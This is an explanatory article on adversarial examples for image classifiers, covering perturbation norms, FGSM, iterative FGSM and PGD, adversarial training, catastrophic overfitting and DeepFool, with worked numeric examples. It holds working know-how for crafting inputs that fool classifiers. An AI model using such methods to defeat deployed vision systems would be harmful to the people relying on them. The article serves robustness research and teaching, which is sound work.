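# FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and substitute-model attacks on image classifiers

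## What is an adversarial example, and how is its size measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the colour values of a panda photograph by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The network GoogLeNet classified the original photograph correctly but classified the altered one as a gibbon.

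The idea of adversarial examples is older than modern neural networks. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters from 2004. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found an effective way to compute adversarial examples from a model's gradients. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) also coined the name, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

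Researchers still often refer to four methods from the next few years: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), DeepFool, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. All four need access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can train a substitute model and create adversarial examples for it, which may also fool the original model.

### Images, classifiers and two kinds of gradient

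A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture h pixels high and w pixels wide is a vector of h × w brightness values. A colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so its vector is three times as long. Researchers usually rescale the values to between 0 and 1, and on that scale the smallest change an 8-bit file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004.

Three collections of pictures recur in the experiments:

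- MNIST holds handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels each, which makes 784 values and ten classes. The pictures are close to pure black and white, so people can still read a digit after fairly large changes.
- CIFAR10 holds colour thumbnails of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. Its ten classes are airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.
- ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks resize them first. One popular network, Inception v3, takes 299 × 299 pixels, which is 268,203 values.

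A classifier is a function from such a vector x to one score per class. The scores are the logits, written Z(x), and the predicted label is the class with the highest one. A last step called softmax turns logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / (exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Zₘ))

People read these as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the classes, so it never changes the label.

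Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. The training program computes how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, while the pictures stay fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the input gradient, which is how fast the loss, or a logit, changes as each pixel value changes. For an MNIST picture, the input gradient is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the training gradient, also computes the input gradient, so anyone who has the weights can get it with little computation.

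### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Take a picture of four pixels, all at 0.5, and write u = x − 0.5 for the distance of each pixel from that starting point. A classifier with three classes, A, B and C, computes these logits:

Z_A = 1 − 2u₁ − u₂ − u₃
Z_B = 2u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄
Z_C = −1 − u₂ + u₄

The weights are (−2, −1, −1, 0) for A, (2, 1, 1, 1) for B and (0, −1, 0, 1) for C, and the biases are 1, 0 and −1. At the starting picture, u is zero, so the logits are 1, 0 and −1, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier correctly labels the picture an A.

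What matters to an attacker is A's lead over its nearest rival:

Z_A − Z_B = 1 − (4u₁ + 2u₂ + 2u₃ + u₄)

The lead starts at 1 and falls fastest along the direction (4, 2, 2, 1). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 lowers the lead by 0.04, while the same change to the fourth pixel lowers it by only 0.01. A's lead over C is larger, at 2. Because this classifier is linear, its logits have the same gradients everywhere. In a real network the gradients change with the picture, so a direction computed at the starting picture can work poorly farther from it.

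### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker has chosen. In the example, that might be C, even though B is closer. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats untargeted attacks as weaker and reports targeted results for a random wrong class, the easiest and the hardest. The difference is large on ImageNet. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that an untargeted attack there may only turn a Siberian husky into an Alaskan malamute.

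In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or nothing at all. NIST's definition of white-box also includes knowledge of the training data, and NIST calls the cases in between gray-box. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers study it because it shows how a model performs in the worst case.

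An adversarial example that an attacker computes on one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training data. The model the attacker wants to fool is the target model, and the transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on another model that the target model misclassifies. For the same two models, the rate can depend on which one is the target. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with one they had hardened by training it on adversarial examples. The hardened network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made on the hardened one.

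### Three measures of size

Call the perturbation δ, the changed picture minus the original. "Slightly" then needs a number, and the literature mostly uses three:

- L0 is how many values differ from the original.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change: square every entry of δ, add them up and take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

They can disagree about which of several changes is smallest. Here are three perturbations of the four-pixel picture, none of which changes its label:

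| Perturbation δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0.3) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0, 0, 0.12, 0.16) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| (0.12, −0.12, 0.12, −0.12) | 4 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Each row is the smallest by one measure, so a ranking of attacks means little unless the norm is known, especially because the four white-box attacks favour different norms.

Published perturbation sizes can be hard to compare for two reasons. First, Carlini and Wagner count L0 in pixels, so changing all three channels of a colour pixel adds one to their total, whereas counting values would add three. Second, for the same change per value, L2 grows with the number of values in the image. Shifting every value by 1/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.004 on any dataset, but an L2 size of 0.11 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR10 and about 2 on a 299 × 299 ImageNet picture.

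### Why a small number need not mean an invisible change

None of the three norms measures how different two pictures look to a person. A picture shifted or rotated slightly looks the same, yet nearly every pixel value changes. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured this for two CIFAR10-sized pictures in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differed, and the L∞ size was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, both far above the usual thresholds.

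More surprisingly, changing only a few pixels can also make people misread an image. Sharif and colleagues made two altered versions of each of 75 MNIST digits. JSMA produced one set, changing 4.9% of the pixels on average where it succeeded, and people still read 97% of those digits correctly. A member of the team edited the other set by hand, trying to mislead both people and the network. Those edits changed slightly fewer pixels, 4.5% on average, or about 35 out of 784, but people read only 3% of the digits correctly.

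That editor was trying to fool people, so the result shows what a threshold permits rather than what attacks usually produce. In the same study, even adversarial examples that the researchers had tried to make inconspicuous cut people's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 91% to 79% at an L∞ size of 0.1.

Lp norms ignore where in an image a change sits, though location can affect how noticeable the change is. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), participants strengthened a change step by step until they could just notice it, and the analysis covered the 42 who passed the attention checks. On a picture of a cat, one perturbation altered 288 red values at random places and another altered 288 red values around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62 (on the 0 to 255 scale) and the change around the eyes at 37. At equal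 strength, the two perturbations have the same size under L0, L2, L∞ and every other Lp norm, so no choice of p could have predicted this difference.

One learned measure, LPIPS, compares a neural network's activations on the two pictures. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it as a stand-in for true perceptual distance, which nobody can compute efficiently. Sen and colleagues also tried a deep-network measure and found that it did not match their participants' judgments either. Researchers still use pixel norms largely because they are simple and earlier results use them. It seems best to treat these norms as a convention for comparing attacks, because a smaller L2 size means that an attack did better by that measure, not that people are less likely to notice the change.

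### Spending a budget or seeking the smallest change

Attacks also differ in what they do with a norm. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, sort them into two families. A fixed-budget attack gets an allowance ε and does as much damage as it can within it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct class. A minimum-norm attack looks for the cheapest success:

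minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the label of x + δ not being y

Both kinds of attack must keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Cinà and colleagues class FGSM as fixed-budget and the other three white-box attacks as minimum-norm. Researchers normally score a fixed-budget attack by its success rate at the chosen ε, and a minimum-norm attack by the mean or median size of its perturbations, so the published results cannot be compared directly. To compare the two kinds, Cinà and colleagues run a fixed-budget attack repeatedly on the same image. They double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have bracketed the smallest budget that works, then narrow that range by bisection.

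Minimum-norm results are more informative than a success rate at a single ε, because the list of smallest distances gives the success rate at every ε. Comparing models at only one ε can mislead. Suppose that fooling model P takes a change of 0.04 on each of three pictures, while fooling model Q takes 0.01 on one picture and 0.08 on the other two. At ε = 0.02, an attacker fools P on none of the pictures and Q on one, so P looks safer. At ε = 0.05, the attacker fools P on all three and Q still on only one, so Q looks safer. Rankings of real models also change with ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied ε for hardened CIFAR10 models under the L2 norm and found that 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking.

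For both families, the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest distance. A better attack might find a shorter one, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

### The search of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues went after the smallest change directly. For a chosen wrong class t they wanted the δ of least L2 size that makes the classifier answer t. Stated that way the problem is very hard to solve, partly because the condition is all or nothing: for most small changes to the picture the label stays put, and an optimiser gets no hint of which way to go. So they replaced the condition with a loss that falls smoothly as the model's answer moves towards t, and minimised a sum:

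c · ‖δ‖₂² + loss(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The constant c weights the length of δ against the other term. A large c keeps δ short but may leave the label unchanged, while a small c changes the label but may make δ longer than necessary. The best value varies between images, so the method solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the shortest δ that changes the label. The attack is named after its solver, L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

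Wiyatno and colleagues report that the search succeeded on many pictures against AlexNet and QuocNet, leading image networks of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues call it reliable. But it takes a lot of computation, because each picture needs several complete optimisations, each with many passes through the network. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen that training a network on its own adversarial examples could improve it, but doing that at scale meant running the search repeatedly inside the training loop, which took too much computation to be practical in 2013.

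## How does FGSM change an image with a single gradient step?

The fast gradient sign method replaces that long search with one calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, partly so that researchers could afford to train networks on adversarial examples. The attack computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction:

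x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here J is the training loss, y is the correct class, and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### Why the attack keeps only the sign

Write g for the input gradient. For a small enough perturbation δ, the loss is close to a linear function of δ:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

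An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, independently of the other entries. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately by setting δᵢ to ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where gᵢ is negative. This raises the linearised loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), the largest increase possible within the budget. A pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as a pixel with a large one, because changing every pixel by ε gives the same L∞ norm as changing only one.

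For the four-pixel classifier, the gradient of the loss at the starting picture is about (1.16, 0.49, 0.58, 0.33). Every sign is positive, so FGSM raises all four pixels by ε. A's lead over B becomes

1 − (4 + 2 + 2 + 1)ε = 1 − 9ε

and the label changes to B once ε passes 1/9, or about 0.111. The perturbation then has an L2 size of 2ε, about 0.222. At ε = 0.12, the logits are 0.52 for A, 0.60 for B and −1 for C. The perturbation (0.12, −0.12, 0.12, −0.12) from the earlier table has the same L∞ size, but its signs partly cancel and A stays ahead by 0.64.

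A targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class t instead of raising the loss for the correct one:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, t))

Wiyatno and colleagues describe the untargeted step as "undoing training", while the targeted step works like training the picture to fit the wrong label. In the example, a targeted step toward B also raises all four pixels, so the two versions make the same change. In both versions, the attacker then clips the result to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, so an upward step has no effect on a pixel already at 1.

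### Many small changes add up

When Goodfellow and colleagues published the attack, researchers suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The three authors argued the opposite, that networks are too linear. Take a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by

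ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The largest change to any pixel is still ε, however many pixels there are, but the shift in the score grows with n. Suppose that m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255. An MNIST picture, with 784 values, allows a shift of 0.03, while a 299 × 299 colour picture allows a shift of 10.5. The comparison assumes that the weights of the larger model are just as big on average, and if they are smaller, the gap narrows. Random noise of the same L∞ size does much less, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

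Many popular deep networks, though not linear overall, are built from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST digit along its FGSM direction and found that the logits changed in nearly straight lines over long stretches. They also tested FGSM on a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives confident answers only near patterns it has stored. The attack still often caused errors, but the network's confidence in its wrong answers averaged 1.2%.

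| Model | Dataset | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is a neural network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is large, about 64 of the 255 grey levels, but "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" considers it fair for nearly black-and-white digits. The CIFAR10 budget is not on the 0-to-1 scale, because the pictures were preprocessed so that their values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

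For logistic regression, the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation within the budget, because there are only two classes and the score is linear. A logistic regression model that separated 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of the altered digits at ε = 0.25.

### Why a larger step may not help

FGSM is less reliable on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio report that their Inception v3 network misclassified about 22% of unaltered pictures and 63% to 69% of pictures altered with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. A budget sixteen times as large therefore raised the error rate by only a few points. The same researchers tested larger budgets in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). The network's accuracy stayed about level up to 32/255, then fell slowly to almost zero at 128/255, where people could not recognise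 the pictures either.

The cause is curvature: the input gradient changes as the picture moves. Take a loss that depends on the changes to two pixels and rises by

2u₁ + u₂ − 30u₁u₂

At the start, the gradient is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both pixels and the loss rises by 3ε − 30ε². That is 0.075 at ε = 0.05 but zero at ε = 0.1, so doubling the step wipes out the gain. An attacker with the same budget of 0.1 can instead take steps of 0.05 and compute the gradient again after each one:

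| Step | u₁ | u₂ | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

After the first step, the gradient for the second pixel has changed sign, so the attack starts changing that pixel in the opposite direction. From the second step on, the first pixel stays at 0.10 because it has reached the limit of the perturbation budget. The final rise of 0.40 is the largest the budget allows.

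### Iterative FGSM and PGD

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* introduced this repair as the basic iterative method, which many people call iterative FGSM:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y)))

The clipping keeps each value within ε of the original image and inside the valid pixel range. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size α of 1/255 and, at ε = 16/255, took 20 steps, four more than the minimum to change a value by ε. At that ε, one Inception v3 network misclassified 65% of FGSM images and 78% of iterative ones. When the iterative attack targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, the error rate was almost 100%.

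Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the same kind of step but usually starts from a random point within the budget. After each step it projects the picture back to the nearest allowed point, which for an L∞ budget is the same as clipping. The attacker can also restart it several times and keep the result with the highest loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places but with very similar final losses. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The experiment supports this but cannot rule out rare points with a far higher loss.

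The extra steps made a clear difference on a CIFAR10 network that the team had hardened against PGD. At ε = 8/255, the network classified 56.1% of FGSM images correctly, but only 50.0% of images from seven-step PGD and 45.8% from 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by about ten points.

### Training on FGSM examples

Adversarial training shows the network altered pictures with their correct labels, and makes new ones as the weights change. Mądry and colleagues write its goal as a problem inside a problem:

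minimise over the weights: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y) ]

The inner part of adversarial training is an attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. No practical method can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so they all approximate it. FGSM does this with the least computation. It adds one gradient computation to each training step, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs. PGD with N steps adds N gradient computations to each training step.

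Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST, giving equal weight to the loss on the original images and the loss on their FGSM versions. The network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence was still 81.4% when it was wrong. A network trained instead on images with random changes of ±ε to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

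Training on FGSM images has a flaw that testing with FGSM cannot reveal. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network this way and found that it classified 88.7% of attacked images correctly at ε = 8/255, but only 76.6% of unattacked ones. They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a single step is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

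Label leaking disappeared when they trained and tested with a single step towards the least likely class, which doesn't use the correct label. The network then classified about 74% of one-step adversarial examples correctly at every budget they tested. But label leaking was not the only problem, because when they attacked the network with the iterative version at 8/255, its accuracy was 3.0%, barely above the 1.8% of a network without adversarial training.

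### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter found in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that FGSM training often works for a while and then collapses, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Their plain version ended with 85.18% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 pictures and 0.00% under PGD at ε = 8/255. Starting each FGSM step from a random point within the budget raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.06%. With other speed-ups, they trained a network to about 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes. They considered this as good as PGD training, but in their own comparison, seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% in 69 minutes.

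The collapse is sudden. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), a network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% at around epoch 23, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who monitored only FGSM, the training attack, would have thought the network had improved.

They explain the collapse by the curvature of the loss. FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the input gradient stays the same throughout the perturbation budget. Before the collapse this was roughly true, and PGD raised the loss at most 5% more than FGSM did. Then the gradients at nearby points began to differ, and the FGSM step began to land on images that the network classified correctly, though the network can still misclassify images partway along the step. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports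 that after the collapse, a shorter FGSM step fools the network more often than the full-length step used in training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that a random start helps mainly because it makes the average perturbation shorter, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. Wong and colleagues had thought that it helped by giving the network a wider variety of perturbations. To test that explanation, Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the variety by running PGD training with every perturbation pushed to a corner of the budget, where each pixel has moved by exactly ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They also found that plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as the random start (45.35% against 45.60%) when they stopped training early.

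The random start also has limits. In their experiments it failed completely at a budget of 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that in longer training runs it only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a different remedy, GradAlign, which adds a penalty when the input gradients at two nearby points point in different directions.

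### Single-step training in 2026

Researchers have since proposed many more remedies. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty training methods under equal conditions. Pan and Yao used each method to train the same network design three times, for 100 epochs each time and without extra data. The table shows CIFAR10 accuracy at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

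| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 min |
| NuAT | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 49 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 min |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on validation pictures, which can be one from before the collapse. LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered pictures. Both come within half a point of PGD in less than half the time.

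Reliability is a bigger problem than average accuracy. NuAT fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset, where PGD with averaged weights reached 26.9%. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points, so results could vary widely between training runs.

Researchers still don't agree on how to explain the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger. That would fit well with label leaking, where the perturbation itself reveals the correct label. These accounts may describe different aspects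 of the collapse.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studied the collapse by repeating plain FGSM training and saving the network every 100 batches, together with a running average of its weights. Between two of these snapshots, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD stayed at 44% to 46%. Pan then moved step by step from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD. Because the loss barely changes, it provides almost no signal for moving the weights back.

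Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on the validation images drops more than eight points below its best. He combines this with a single-step method that penalises differences between the logits of original and altered images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset averaged 50.45%, level with PGD training for about half the computation. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.15%, slightly above PGD, although the reset never triggered there.

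With only four runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset also cannot save plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts there too. One run lost its robustness on the test images while its validation score stayed high, so the reset would not have been triggered. Single-step training can now match PGD on these small-image benchmarks, but nobody can yet guarantee that a particular run will not collapse. Developers still need to test the finished network with a strong iterative attack, since a good score against FGSM may only reflect gradient masking.

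## How does DeepFool find the nearest decision boundary?

DeepFool estimates how far an image is from the nearest decision boundary, where the top class ties with another, and moves the image just across it. Unlike FGSM and PGD, it therefore doesn't need a perturbation budget ε set in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed the attack to measure robustness. They divide the L2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label by the L2 norm of the image, then average this ratio over the test set.

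### Projection onto a flat boundary

Start with a linear classifier that has two classes and a single score, f(x) = w·x + b. It outputs one class where f is positive and the other where f is negative, so the boundary is the flat surface on which f is zero. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. For a given length of δ, this change is largest when δ points along w or directly against it, and it then equals ‖w‖‖δ‖, where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a perturbation of length at least |f(x)|/‖w‖, and the shortest one is

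r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

This is the projection of the picture onto the boundary, the straight path that meets it at a right angle.

With more than two classes, the current class y has a boundary with every other class k. If the logits are linear, the distance to each boundary is

|Zₖ − Z_y| / ‖∇Zₖ − ∇Z_y‖

DeepFool computes this for every k, takes the smallest and projects the picture onto that boundary. The gap between the scores is not enough by itself, because a class that is far behind may catch up quickly as the picture changes. For the four-pixel classifier, the distances are:

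| Rival of A | Score gap | Gradient difference | Its length | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | (4, 2, 2, 1) | 5 | 0.20 |
| C | 2 | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 2.45 | 0.82 |

The boundary with B is nearer, so the step is (4, 2, 2, 1)/25, or (0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04), which makes the scores of A and B equal at 0.52. DeepFool then lengthens the perturbation by 2%, which puts B ahead, 0.53 to 0.51. The perturbation's L2 size is now 0.204, compared with the 0.222 FGSM needed to change the same label. But DeepFool changes the first pixel by 0.163, which is more than FGSM's largest change to any pixel, about 0.111.

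### The loop for a curved network

In a real network the boundaries are curved, so DeepFool treats the logits as linear for one step at a time:

1. Compute the logits and their input gradients at the current picture.
2. Use them to estimate the distance to every other class.
3. Move the picture by the projection step for the nearest class.
4. Repeat from the new picture until the label changes.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

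The last multiplication is there because the steps can approach the boundary without ever crossing it. Take a two-class example with two pixels, where u is again the change from the starting picture and the label changes when this score falls below zero:

f = 1 − 2u₁ − u₂ + 5u₂²

| Step | u₁ | u₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.160 | 0.008 |
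| 3 | 0.484 | 0.159 | 0.000006 |

The score is almost zero after three steps but still positive. Lengthening the total perturbation by 2% makes it −0.017, and the label changes.

If the image had a single pixel, DeepFool's step would be −f/f′, the same step Newton's method uses to find where a function equals zero. With many pixels, the linearised equation has infinitely many solutions, and DeepFool takes the one nearest to the current image. Mathematicians call this the normal flow method. The attack needs few steps because Newton's method converges very quickly near a solution. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually fooled their networks in fewer than three iterations.

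Each iteration needs a gradient for every class. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) put the total at 2CK forward and backward passes for C classes and K steps, with K typically about 3, or about 6,000 passes with 1,000 classes. Software can reduce this by considering fewer classes, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes among DeepFool's settings.

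### Why the result may not be the smallest change

DeepFool is greedy because each step takes the shortest path from the current picture to the estimated boundary, without trying to stay close to the original. In the two-pixel example, the first step raises u₂ by 0.2 and the next lowers it by 0.04. After three steps the perturbation is 0.509 long, although a boundary point near (0.477, 0.070) is only 0.482 from the starting picture.

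Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool was not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though they believed it came close. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) later proved that, for two classes, DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary if it is close enough and the gradient nearby changes slowly and never becomes too small. The proof does not show that the steps converge to the nearest point on the boundary.

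### Other norms and chosen classes

The same approach works for other norms. To measure perturbations in an Lp norm, DeepFool measures the gradient difference in the Lq norm for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L2, q is also 2. For L∞, q is 1, so the attack adds up the absolute values of the gradient difference w and takes the step

r = |score gap| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) · sign(w)

In the four-pixel example, B is at an L∞ distance of 1/9 and C at 1/2, so the attack raises every pixel by 1/9. FGSM produces the same perturbation at the budget where A and B tie. The L∞ version therefore resembles an iterative FGSM that calculates its own step length and follows the difference between two logits instead of the training loss. The formulas apply only when p ≥ 1, so they do not cover L0.

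DeepFool is untargeted because each step goes towards the nearest boundary, and the class on the other side can change between steps. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a simple targeted variant in which every step goes towards the boundary with a chosen class. But reaching that boundary may not produce the chosen label, because a third class may score higher there. In the four-pixel example, the step to the boundary between A and C is about (0.67, 0, 0.33, 0.33). It gives A and C equal scores of −0.67 but raises B's score to 2, so the label becomes B.

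That step would also raise the first pixel from 0.5 to 1.17, which is outside the valid range. DeepFool ignores this range when it computes a step and clips the values afterwards, so the clipped image may fall short of the boundary.

### Training on DeepFool examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether training on DeepFool examples could make networks more robust. They took two trained MNIST networks and two trained CIFAR10 networks and trained each for five more epochs at half the learning rate. In separate runs, they used only DeepFool examples, only FGSM examples or only the original images, and kept the images the same throughout.

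Training on DeepFool examples raised measured robustness by about 50% on the MNIST networks and 40% on Network in Network (NIN), one of the CIFAR10 models. FGSM examples could lower it. They also made the networks less accurate on unaltered test pictures, while DeepFool examples slightly improved accuracy:

| Network | Error after original pictures | After DeepFool examples | After FGSM examples |
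|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The team's explanation is that FGSM changes the images too much, with perturbations about five times as large as DeepFool's. A large enough change can make a 1 look like a 7, and the network then learns to call it a 1. To test this, the team doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training on them. Robustness fell as the perturbations grew. Only their size had changed, so this is good evidence that size affects robustness.

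This result is weaker evidence against FGSM training in general. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on original and altered pictures together, and their error on ordinary MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. The gains from DeepFool examples are also uncertain, because the DeepFool team measured them with DeepFool itself. The team had shown that testing a network with the same attack used to train it can mislead. When they fine-tuned NIN on FGSM examples and tested it with FGSM, the test exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first epoch. A stronger attack might have corrected DeepFool's measurements in the same way.

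### SuperDeepFool and the gap from the minimum

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, including one of DeepFool's inventors, later showed that DeepFool's perturbations are often far from the smallest possible. The smallest perturbation must end exactly on the boundary and, if the boundary is smooth, meet it at a right angle. DeepFool's perturbations often do neither. When the team shortened them for 1,000 CIFAR10 pictures, the success rate fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length, so many had gone well past the boundary. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's perpendicular should be 1, but it was 0.89 for the small network LeNet and only 0.14 for the deeper ResNet-18.

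Both faults appear in the two-pixel example if the curved term changes sign:

f = 1 − 2u₁ − u₂ − 5u₂²

DeepFool's first step is again (0.4, 0.2), with a length of 0.447, but it now overshoots the boundary to a score of −0.2. Shortening the step until the score is zero reduces its length to 0.382. The nearest boundary point is 0.324 away, in a different direction.

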